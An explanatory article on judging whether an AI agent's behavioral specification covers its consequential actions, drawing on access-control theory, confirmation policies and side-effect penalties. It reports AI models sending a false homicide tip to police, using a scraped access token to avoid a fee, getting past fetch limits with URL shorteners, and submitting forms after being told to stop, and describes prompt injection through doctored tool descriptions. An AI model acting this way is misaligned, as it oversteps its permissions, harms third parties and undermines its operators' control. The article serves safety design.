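# How to know whether an agent's behavioral specification covers all its consequential actions

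## What it means for a specification to cover an agent's actions

A behavioral specification is the full set of rules, permissions and instructions saying what an agent must, may and must not do. Most of the agents discussed here are programs built around a large language model that carry out tasks by acting on other systems, such as by sending messages, changing records or filling in web forms. An agent can follow its specification exactly and still do harm because nobody thought to write a rule for some kind of action. Engineers knew this problem from control software and chemical plants long before language models existed, and many of the methods for finding such omissions come from those fields.

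### The false police tip of July 2026

On July 18, 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia Police Department an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the model as small, fast, and good at coding and operating a computer. Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with several other cases in which the company's models took unintended actions on real websites.

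In an automated test, Anthropic had Claude make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. The instructions prohibited it from logging in anywhere, opening an account, entering personal data, buying anything or sending anything "destructive". Anthropic said, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". One of the pages was about a killing and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

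The act seems to break none of the five prohibitions. The model did not log in, open an account, buy anything or give a name. A false sighting deletes nothing and damages no system, so it is not destructive in the usual computing sense. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) also reads the instruction in that sense. Misleading a murder inquiry is arguably destructive in a wider sense, and a careful human temp might well have taken the word that way, but the wording left the model to choose between the two readings.

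Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors in its report to persistence. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes its definition, in which a model that cannot complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping". That fits some of the other cases well, such as one where a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. It fits the tip poorly, because no restriction stood in the model's way. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's different explanation for the tip, which is that Claude seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If that is right, a rule against trying to deceive people might not have helped either, because the model thought its text was a sample. A rule against sending text through a stranger's live form would have applied regardless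 of what the model thought it was doing.

### Action types, consequences and defaults

This is a reason to write and count rules by action type, which groups actions by their effects on the world. "Send a message to an outsider" is one action type, whether the agent uses email, a web form or a chat program, and whether it regards the message as a sample or as testimony.

A specification needs rules only for consequential types of action, meaning those whose effects are hard or impossible to undo, or fall on people who did not agree to them. The tip clearly qualifies, because neither the victim's family nor the investigators had agreed to it. Venkat Margapuri of Villanova University, whom Novaknown quotes, calls unauthorized form submission "a high-risk action". The damage was small because the tip happened to land in spam and no person reviewed it. Under the same instructions, the same text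 could have reached a detective, so this type of action is consequential even though this instance did little damage.

A specification also has a default rule, written or not, for actions that no other rule mentions. The system can allow them, refuse them or refer them to a person. In Anthropic's test, the system allowed actions that the list did not forbid. Refusing them by default would have stopped the tip, but probably also a lot of harmless form-filling. Referring them would have sent a question to a staff member late on a Saturday night, in a test meant to run unattended. Audits of tool permissions give some idea of how much this choice matters in practice.

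A default determines what an agent does when its designers did not foresee a type of action, but they still have not considered that action. If the default is refusal, their omissions become safer, but the agent may refuse something it urgently ought to do, such as reporting a gas leak.

If a specification relies on a capable agent's good judgment to fill its gaps, that judgment becomes the default rule, so someone has to find out how it handles the types of action nobody listed. Relying on judgment has some merit, because human employees also use it where they have no rules. Employers don't give new clerks a rule about inventing murder tips, for example. Anthropic is changing its training to reduce such behavior, but according to Bot Mutiny, it also acknowledged that alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developers intend) is not yet sufficient alone, at least in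 the short term.

### An office assistant with five tools

The remaining terms are easier to explain with an invented example, in which a heating firm uses an AI agent as an office assistant. The agent acts by calling tools, which are operations such as sending an email or running a shell command. With each call, the agent supplies arguments, such as an email's address and text, and gets a result back. The firm has given its assistant five tools and four rules.

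| Tool | What it does | Rule that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| read_file | Returns the contents of a file | The assistant may read any file in the shared folder |
| update_record | Changes or deletes an entry in the customer database | The assistant must ask a manager before it deletes a customer record |
| send_email | Sends an email from the firm's address | The assistant must not email customer data to anyone outside the firm |
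| submit_form | Fills in and submits a form on a website | The assistant must not buy anything |
| run_command | Runs a typed instruction on the firm's server | None |

Actions are allowed by default. These are sensible rules that a manager might write quickly, and each addresses a worry that comes easily to mind.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard that servers use to offer tools to the application running the agent, called the host. The heating firm's list of five tools can therefore change. If someone connects the host to another server, such as one for the firm's bank account, the assistant gains new tools while the four rules stay the same.

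A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions, with their arguments and results. For example, the assistant's trace might show that it read the price list and emailed a quotation to a customer, and that the mail server accepted the message. Anthropic found most of its cases in traces. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, describes a review of transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests and only later widened to lower-risk runs. The tip had been in the logs for ten weeks when the company found it on September 28. Rijo points out that Anthropic has published neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed, so nobody outside the company can work out a rate. Even a complete set of traces would omit any type of action that the agent has not yet used.

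### Missing rules, scope errors and rule violations

Suppose the assistant emails the whole customer list to a parts supplier, despite the firm's adequate rule against it. This is a failure of compliance, not coverage, so more rules would not help. The firm needs a more obedient model or a filter that stops the email.

Anthropic's report, as quoted by Novaknown, describes a real instance. In a test related to the police case, the company told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times, the model submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page. The rule was clear and named the right action, but the model misjudged the website.

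Now suppose the assistant, while clearing up the firm's paperwork, uses submit_form to tell the building inspectorate that a boiler has passed its safety check. Nobody at the firm has ever considered whether the assistant may make statements to public authorities. This is a missing rule, because the specification has no verdict for this type of action and the default allows the statement.

A scope error is harder to notice because a relevant rule exists. The rule names the action type but gets the target, the extent or the circumstances wrong. For example, the manager asks the assistant to tidy up duplicate entries, and it overwrites every field of a customer's record with blanks. The firm has a rule about destroying customer records, but the manager wrote it with deletion in mind, and blanking a record is not deletion. The rule on customer data has the same weakness, because it forbids emailing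 the data to outsiders but not pasting it into a web form or uploading it with run_command.

It seems more useful to treat the police tip as a missing rule than as a scope error. If we group actions by their effects on the world, the tip is a case of giving information to an authority, which none of the five prohibitions covers. One could also call it a scope error, since the instruction not to "submit anything destructive" does concern submissions and, on that view, was too narrow. But someone who saw it that way would adjust the word "destructive" rather than ask what else an agent might tell a police force, a court or a tax office, and by what other routes.

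In another case in Anthropic's report, Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. This could be either a broken rule or a gap in the rule's scope. Claude broke a rule if it had been clearly instructed to avoid certain pages. If the limit was only a filter that checked addresses against a list, the fault is one of scope, because the filter's author overlooked that one page can have two addresses. Telling which happened often requires reading the rule as well as the trace.

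### Coverage as a fraction

Coverage is the share of consequential action types for which the specification gives a deliberate verdict:

coverage = (consequential action types with a deliberate verdict) ÷ (all consequential action types)

The verdict may be to allow, to forbid or to ask. "Deliberate" means that somebody considered that type of action and chose the verdict. An explicit permission therefore counts, but an action allowed only by default does not. A catch-all such as "do nothing harmful" does not count either, unless its author had the type in mind. Otherwise a single sentence would give any specification 100 percent coverage, and the ban on destructive submissions shows that such a sentence can have little value.

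Suppose the heating firm's manager tries the calculation and lists six consequential action types: destroying a customer record, sending customer data outside the firm, spending the firm's money, making a statement to a public authority, changing what a customer owes, and installing or removing software. Three of these have a deliberate verdict in the rules, so coverage appears to be 3/6, or 50 percent. (The permission to read files adds nothing, since reading a file in the shared folder is not consequential by itself.) The next day a colleague thinks of four more: promising a refund, giving someone access to the firm's accounts, publishing something in the firm's name, and canceling a repair visit in January. Coverage is now 3/10, although the rules and tools are the same.

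If every type that has a verdict is also on the list, the true figure splits into two factors:

true coverage = (types with a verdict ÷ types on the list) × (types on the list ÷ all types)

For the firm, that is 3/6 × 6/10 = 3/10. The manager can raise the first factor to 1 in an afternoon by writing three more rules. The second factor is harder to determine because it measures how complete the list is, and computing it requires knowing all the types, including those nobody has thought of. The count of ten could also be too low, just as the count of six was.

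The fraction has other, less important weaknesses that can still mislead. It depends on how finely the manager divides the types. If he or she splits statements to authorities into statements to the tax office, the inspectorate and the police, coverage falls from 3/10 to 3/12. Two percentages are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of types. The fraction also gives every type equal weight, so a missing rule about wiping the server lowers coverage no more than a missing rule about repair visits. Finally, it counts a type as covered even when the verdict contains a scope error, so a firm with full coverage could still have a customer's record overwritten with blanks.

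Designers can also increase coverage without adding rules, by removing some of the agent's abilities. Anthropic did this when it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. An agent with no outside connection cannot send a tip to anyone. But most working agents need outside access to do their jobs, and removing a single tool can leave other ways to take the same action. Without submit_form, for example, the heating firm's assistant can still email the inspectorate.

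Methods for finding omissions deal with the unknown denominator in one of two ways. Some try to estimate it, for example from how often new action types appear as people read more traces. Most replace it with something countable: the agent's tools, the combinations of conditions in a table of rules, the parts of a formal model, or known incidents. Anthropic used known incidents when it tested its new blocking software against the cases in its report. The software stopped all of them, which is a perfect score measured only against known cases. The heating firm could also get a perfect score by writing a rule for each of its five tools, even if the rule for run_command only required the assistant to log its commands.

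## Listing what an agent can do

Counting an agent's tools is the easiest substitute for counting all its action types, because the host already has a list of the tools. An inventory starts with that list and adds each tool's arguments, the credentials it runs with, the resources it can reach, and its effects on those resources. The rules have to cover the effects, and the other details mostly help identify them.

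### From tool names to effects

Real tool lists can be long. The official MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, had 83 tools in its June 2026 version, and the copy that GitHub hosts itself had four more (GitHub, 2026). By default, a user gets 41 of them. The tools' names are a poor guide to what they can do. Only delete_file has "delete" in its name, but six other tools can delete something, such as a comment, a label or a review, if the agent supplies the right argument. Audits of tool permissions show how many destructive tools a keyword search misses. Similarly, create_gist stores a snippet of text, but it can also publish the snippet if the agent turns on the optional "public" switch.

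Credentials determine which of these calls will succeed. GitHub's documentation lists the permission, or scope, each tool needs, and reading a file, deleting a file and merging code all need the same one. Granting that scope so that an agent can read private code also lets it delete the code. The list of visible tools can also depend on the credential. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that the server would hide tools that an older type of access token cannot use. With the newer type, the server shows every tool and GitHub refuses forbidden calls, so the list can include tools the agent cannot use.

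A tool may be able to access far more than its purpose requires. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that many MCP servers run as programs on the user's machine and inherit the host's privileges. If the heating firm's read_file runs under the manager's account, only the tool's own code stops it from reading the payroll.

For the office assistant, the finished inventory might look like this:

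| Tool | Arguments | Credentials | Resources within reach | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_file | File path | Server account | Shared folder | Reads documents |
| update_record | Customer, field, new value | Database login | Customer database | Changes or destroys customer data |
| send_email | Recipients, text, attachments | Firm's mail account | Any inbox | Discloses information, makes promises in the firm's name |
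| submit_form | Web address, field contents | Saved logins, if any | Any website with a form | Makes statements to strangers, places orders |
| run_command | Any text | Server account | The server and whatever it connects to | All of the above, plus installing and removing software |

The last column takes the most work, because a tool's description covers only what its author mentioned. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every outgoing message to attackers. An inventory based on the server's description would have listed "sends an email" and missed the extra recipient. Someone has to read the code or watch the tool run to find such effects.

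### Effects on resources as the unit

Listing the office assistant's actions by tool name is too coarse, because run_command can do what the other four tools do. It can use ordinary server programs to print a file, edit the database, send mail and submit a web form. A single verdict on run_command would have to suit everything from listing a folder to wiping the disk.

Listing individual commands fails because there are too many of them. A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ possible strings of 100 characters. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still endlessly many working commands that delete the same file.

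An effect on a resource, such as "destroy a customer record", is a workable unit between the two, because the entry is the same whether the assistant uses update_record or runs a database command.

Bühler and colleagues built a general vocabulary of this kind for MCP servers. They collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched each to Android permissions. After comparing the result with Apple's desktop permission system, they dropped items that only make sense on a phone, merged overlapping ones and added a few that desktop programs need. This left 18 capabilities, including reading files, deleting files, executing commands and outgoing network access. They then had language models read the code of 296 popular servers and list the capabilities each one needs. About 83 percent needed outgoing network access, 74 percent needed to read files and 49 percent needed to write them.

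To check the generated lists, two of the researchers wrote their own for 48 servers, which took each of them eight hours. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries, or 96.4 percent. This percentage makes the generated lists look more accurate than they are, because most servers use only a few capabilities, so most of the agreement is on capabilities a server does not use. The lists differed on at least one entry for 20 of the 48 servers. In 23 of the 29 differences, the model had omitted a capability, which is the worse kind of error in an inventory.

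The team also sent generated lists to the developers of 96 servers. About a quarter replied, and none of them reported a missing capability. The servers whose developers replied may have had better lists. Still, a firm would probably find more omissions by having two people write inventories separately than by asking one to check the other's.

A more basic limit is that this vocabulary describes effects on the computer, not on the world. "Outgoing network access" covers both fetching a weather forecast and sending the false police tip. In one of the team's tests, a doctored tool description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The team's blocking software could not stop this because the transfers used only permitted access. The researchers also say their list may not be exhaustive. The heating firm would need someone who knows the business to add entries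 such as "change what a customer owes" and "make a statement to the inspectorate".

### Harmless tools in combination

The assistant can send a private document to anyone by opening it with read_file and emailing the contents with send_email, though neither tool can do this alone. Errico and colleagues describe how an agent can disclose confidential data this way without an attacker, while chaining valid calls to finish a task. They add that nobody can determine the exact sequence of calls in advance.

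Nor can anyone review all the possible sequences. With k tools, there are kⁿ sequences of n calls, even before counting different arguments:

| Calls in the sequence | 5 tools | 87 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 7,569 |
| 3 | 125 | 658,503 |
| 5 | 3,125 | About 5 billion |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | About 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

At a million sequences per second, checking the last entry would take almost 800,000 years.

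A much shorter way to find leaks is to trace where information can come from and where it can go. *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, by the computer scientist Matt Bishop, gives rules for this. Under one of them, "pass", if a user or program can read from one place and write to another, we should assume that information can flow from the first to the second, even though nobody's permissions have changed. The assistant can read the shared folder and write to any inbox, so the inventory needs the entry "disclose the shared folder to anyone with an email address". With ten sources and ten destinations, there are only 100 pairs to consider, however long the sequences of actions are.

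Errico and colleagues repeat a quicker warning sign, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted content may then be able to extract the private data. The office assistant has all three, since it can read customer files, fetch web pages and send email.

A combination of tools can be dangerous without leaking anything. GitHub's server has one tool that edits files in a code repository and another that starts automated workflows. Workflows often run scripts stored in the repository, so an agent with both tools may be able to run code it wrote, as if it had run_command, even though no tool has that name.

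### The safety question

Ideally, a program would take any set of operations and determine whether some sequence of them leads to a forbidden result. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can do this for every set of operations that change permissions on a shared computer.

They describe a system by its access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell contains the rights that the subject has over the object. Part of the heating firm's matrix might be:

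| | Price list | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | own, read | own, read |
| Assistant | read | read, write |
| Supplier | read | (none) |

Commands change the matrix. A command first checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed series of operations. There are only six kinds of operation: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. This command lets the owner of a file share it:

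```
command SHARE(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
```

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could add a given right to a cell that lacked it. Trusted people can usually give rights away, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing those people from the matrix before asking the question. With the manager removed, nobody left in the firm's matrix owns the database, so SHARE cannot give the supplier access to it.

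Now suppose the firm adds a command that gives ownership of a file to anyone who can write to it, so that staff can take over the files of colleagues who have left. The assistant can then take over the database and share it with the supplier, even though each command seems reasonable by itself. Jones, Lipton and Snyder warned in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976) that simple protection operations "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways".

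The proof of the general result uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of instructions. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any of these machines:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
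2. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject at the machine's current position has one more right, which records the machine's state.
3. Each instruction becomes a command that checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them, and enters the new symbol and the new state in the right places.
4. When the machine moves past the last cell used so far, a command creates a new subject.

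At most one command can apply at any moment, so the matrix simulates the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

The original question is whether a right can spread to any new cell. A firm is more likely to ask whether a particular supplier can get access to a particular database. Tripunitara and Li proved in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this second question is also undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

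### Cases that an algorithm can decide

The question becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. Both of the heating firm's commands do, so an algorithm could have found the problem. Tripunitara and Li found that the original proof of this result wrongly ignored commands that delete things, but they repaired it. The question is still NP-complete when the commands are part of the input, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The restriction is also unrealistic, as Harrison and colleagues admit. For example, a single-operation command cannot create a file and also make its creator the owner.

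Bishop describes later work by Harrison and Ruzzo showing that even in systems where nothing is ever deleted, the question is still undecidable if commands can check for two rights, but decidable if they can check for only one.

The take-grant model achieves more by fixing the rules in advance. It represents a system as a graph whose arrows connect subjects and objects and are labeled with rights. A subject with the "take" right over another subject or object can acquire any right that the other holds, and a subject with the "grant" right can give the other any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects and give up rights. Whether someone can obtain a right then depends on whether suitable chains of take and grant arrows connect them to a holder of that right. According to Bishop, an algorithm can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if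 subjects can create any number of new objects. However, because the rules are fixed, a firm cannot add its own conditions, such as a manager's approval.

The theorem can still apply to a real agent with a finite list of tools, because the undecidable systems also have finite lists of commands. They are undecidable because they can keep creating new subjects. Real computers have limited storage, which makes the question decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the question can remain very hard to decide even for systems that cannot create anything new.

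The theorem rules out a method that gives the exact answer for every system, but someone could still prove that a particular system is safe. The heating firm could also accept a cautious answer and assume that the assistant will do anything its permissions might allow. The entry for run_command would then be "anything this account can do", which is correct but not much help in writing rules. This is a good reason to remove run_command if the assistant can work without it, since someone could trace the effects of the other four tools by hand.

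A positive answer to the safety question would cover only permissions. The assistant could email the database's contents to the supplier even if the supplier never gained the right to read it. Bishop's rules for information flow would cover that email but not a false statement to the inspectorate, which can do harm without disclosing anything.

### Tools that appear at run time

Even a careful inventory can go out of date within a day. Errico and colleagues note that users can connect MCP servers without an engineer's review, and that a server's author can change the server after people trust it.

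Hosts also differ in how they handle changes to a server's tools. Sørnes and Zubiaga, in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, describe a change to the code editor Zed that makes it reload the tools automatically when the server sends a notification that tools have been added, removed or modified. On the forum for Cursor, another code editor, a user complains under the heading *MCP* that its command-line version ignores these notifications until the user restarts the session. Two agents connected to the same server can therefore have different tools at the same time.

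The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to put a freshness time on their tool lists, which is how long hosts can reuse a saved copy. Hosts can also ask to be notified when the list changes. These features help a host keep its list current, but they do not check whether anyone has written rules for the new tools.

A tool's name can change even when its effects do not. GitHub (2025) merged its tools for pull requests (proposed code changes) into "fewer, more powerful tools", and in January it merged its project tools into three. A rule that names an old tool may no longer apply to anything, while a rule about deleting project items would still make sense.

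One precaution is to save the reviewed list, including each tool's description and arguments, and have the host compare it with the current list before every session. The host can then withhold any new or altered tool until someone has added its effects to the inventory. This would stop the heating firm's assistant from using a newly connected bank server before anyone had considered payments. The comparison would not detect a change to a server's code if the tool descriptions stayed the same. If that server runs on the firm's machine, software like that of Bühler and colleagues can limit which files and websites it reaches. If it runs elsewhere, the firm has to rely on the server's operator.

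## Deciding which actions are consequential

The heating firm's assistant can rename a file, correct the spelling of a street or read the price list, and none of these actions needs a rule. Coverage counts only consequential action types, so someone has to decide which effects in the inventory are consequential before calculating coverage. If the manager wrongly sets an effect aside as harmless, the mistake is hard to spot later because the effect drops out of the denominator as well as the rules, and coverage looks no worse.

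### Criteria in use

Lists of consequential actions usually mix several criteria:

| Criterion | Example at the heating firm | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse | Deleting the only copy of a customer's service history | Depends on backups and on someone noticing in time |
| Falls on people who did not agree | Telling the inspectorate that a tenant's boiler is safe | Nearly every action affects somebody slightly |
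| Spends money | Ordering a pump | A returnable pump may matter less than a free but binding promise |
| Discloses information | Emailing the customer list to a supplier | Depends on who reads it |
| Changes privileges | Giving a contractor the database password | Any harm comes later, through other actions |
| Speaks in someone's name | Promising a repair date | Includes routine replies |

The top two rows define a consequential action. The other rows are mostly signs that one of these two applies, and they are useful because software can recognize a payment or an outgoing message more easily than it can judge who will suffer from it. A disclosure is hard to reverse because nobody can make the recipient forget it, and a payment is hard to reverse because the payee has to cooperate. A change of privileges fits the definition least well, since an administrator can withdraw a password in seconds.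 But the contractor may have copied the database by then, so the manager should judge such a change by what it makes possible.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on whether someone notices the mistake in time. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an early web-browsing agent, graded actions by their potential harm to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse the result. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and one of these was a medication reminder with the wrong date. The date is easy to correct, but the patient might well not notice the error, because people set reminders so they don't have to remember the date themselves. So when judging whether an action is reversible,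 the manager should ask who would discover a mistake, and when.

### One command, two repositories

Programmers use the command "git push" to upload saved changes from their own computer to a shared code repository. Suppose the heating firm's assistant pushes a folder that contains a file of customer addresses. If the repository is private and only three colleagues can read it, the mistake is minor, and one of them can remove the file. But if the repository is public, strangers can copy the addresses within minutes, and removing the file afterwards won't delete their copies.

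The typed command can be identical in both cases because git usually takes the destination from saved settings, so a rule based only on the command cannot distinguish them. The consequences of a push also depend on circumstances other than its destination. The firm might make a private repository public next year, along with its whole history. A push may also start an automated process that installs the new code on the firm's website, and a push with the "force" option can overwrite a colleague's work.

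"Git push" is therefore a poor entry for a list of consequential actions, and "publish the firm's code or data" is a better one. Marking an action type as harmless because most instances are harmless would be misleading. It is safer to classify the type by the worst target the agent can reach, then explicitly permit the harmless cases under a condition the host can check. The firm might write, "the assistant may push to repositories that are private at the time, without the force option".

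### Actions that need a user's confirmation

Developers of agents that operate computers have to make these choices because their agents must stop and ask before some actions. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sorts actions into three levels. The agent must hand some steps over to the user, such as the last step of changing a password. It must always ask immediately before others, including deleting data, changing sharing settings, installing newly downloaded software, confirming a payment, and "otherwise representing the user to a third party". For a few more, such as logging in to a site or uploading files, permission in the user's original request is enough.

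A rule about representing someone to a third party would have covered the false police tip. The guide also treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, which makes sense because a web page can read a field before anyone submits the form. But the levels do not follow any single criterion. An agent must always ask before unsubscribing from notifications, even though that is easy to reverse, while a user can approve uploads in advance.

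OpenAI wrote that version for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The newer version of *Computer use*, which recommends settings for GPT-6 Astra, has a shorter list of consequential actions: purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse. It leaves the specific approval requirements to separate guidance.

A confirmation rule is useful only if the agent follows it. The usual measure is recall, the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the agent asks first. In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action and measured an average recall of 92 percent. At that rate, an agent that took 100 such actions would take about eight without asking.

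OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmations. OpenAI does not define the score in the card, but it is presumably something close to recall. The least specific category, general confirmations, has the lowest score and has not improved since GPT-5.2, which also scored 0.94.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports how often things went wrong instead of how often the model asked. OpenAI put models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, and ran the tests with and without a written confirmation policy. The figures are percentages, and lower is better:

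| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration (sending data out) | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized outside communication | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

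The policy cut unauthorized transactions by the older model, Sol, by about four-fifths, but it cut data exfiltration and outside communication by only a little over a third, perhaps because a payment is easier to recognize than a disclosure. The policy made much less difference to Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Astra's advantage over Sol in these workplaces is only two- to threefold, far smaller than in some of OpenAI's other tests. That matches the results with the policy, but without it the advantage is more than fivefold.

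None of these figures measures coverage. OpenAI drew Operator's test tasks from the 20 categories in its policy, so an agent could reach 100 percent recall without ever asking about a type of action that OpenAI had overlooked.

Making the list very long works badly because people stop reading the questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Many of those actions were probably fine, but someone who approves nearly everything may also approve an action that isn't.

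### Measuring side effects without a list

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward, have tried to avoid listing consequential actions. They penalize the agent for side effects in general, and calculate the penalty from what each action makes possible or impossible.

Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the reachability of a state x from a state s as

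R(s → x) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to x, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in x and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline b, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and averages the losses over all states in the set S:

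penalty(s) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σₓ max(R(b → x) − R(s → x), 0)

Suppose a customer's record can be intact, archived or deleted. The assistant can archive, restore or delete it in one step, but cannot bring back a deleted record. With γ = 0.9 and an intact record as the baseline, the reachabilities are:

| State to reach | From intact | From archived | From deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
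| Archived | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

Deleting the record costs 19 times as much as archiving it, although nobody told the agent that deletion was bad.

The main objection is that somebody has to define the set of states. If the assistant emails the record to a supplier, the record stays intact and the penalty is zero, unless the designer included what the supplier knows in the description of the world. The designer can therefore forget features of the world, just as they could forget types of action. Any real office also has far too many states to compare them all.

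Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its real task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still expect for goal i if it took action a in state s. The penalty is the total change compared with a baseline action a₀, usually doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

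The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty, where a larger λ makes it more cautious.

For the same record, the two auxiliary goals could be sending the customer invoices and having free disk space. If the assistant does nothing, it can achieve 10 points on each. Archiving the record changes this to 9 and 11, and deleting it to 0 and 12. The penalties are (1 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.1 for archiving and (10 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.6 for deleting. If tidying up earns 0.5 either way and λ is 1, archiving scores 0.4 and deleting −0.1, so the assistant archives. If λ is 10, archiving scores −0.5, so the assistant does nothing.

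The gain in disk space counts toward the penalty just as the lost invoices do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that counting both gains and losses helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or protect particular abilities.

The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in simple simulated grid worlds, even randomly generated goals made agents cautious while leaving them effective. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals often stays able to pursue the correct one, which the designer failed to write down. This approach could therefore protect some things that nobody thought to mention.

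But the main objection to this measure is that it tracks only what the agent itself can still do. After sending the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Claude could pursue practically any goal as well as before, so the penalty would have been close to zero. It would not have counted a detective's wasted afternoon. The designer could add an auxiliary goal about solving homicides, but only after foreseeing that the agent might affect police work.

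Someone also has to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts it while the agent runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable. Nobody can calculate either penalty exactly for an agent with email and a web browser. A manager sorting an inventory can still apply the idea behind both penalties by asking what the firm could do before an action that it could not do afterwards.

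### What an omission costs

An agent whose goal omits something people value may still leave that thing alone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when it does not.

In this model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. True utility depends on all of them, but the designer gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of them (J < L). The robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy. The attributes share a resource constraint, so once the resources are fully used, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute k also has a minimum value, bₖ.

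They prove that if the proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it mentions, and the robot's changes settle into a final state, then every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum in the final state, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, and get a higher proxy score, so the state would not be final.

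Here is an example with two attributes. The heating firm's assistant has ten hours of running time a day to divide between answering customers and checking its answers. Suppose the true value of its work is the hours spent answering multiplied by the hours spent checking, but the firm rewards only the hours spent answering. The assistant begins with one hour of answering, five of checking and four idle:

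| Stage | Answering | Checking | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Idle hours used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Checking cut to 2 hours | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Checking cut to 0.1 hours | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

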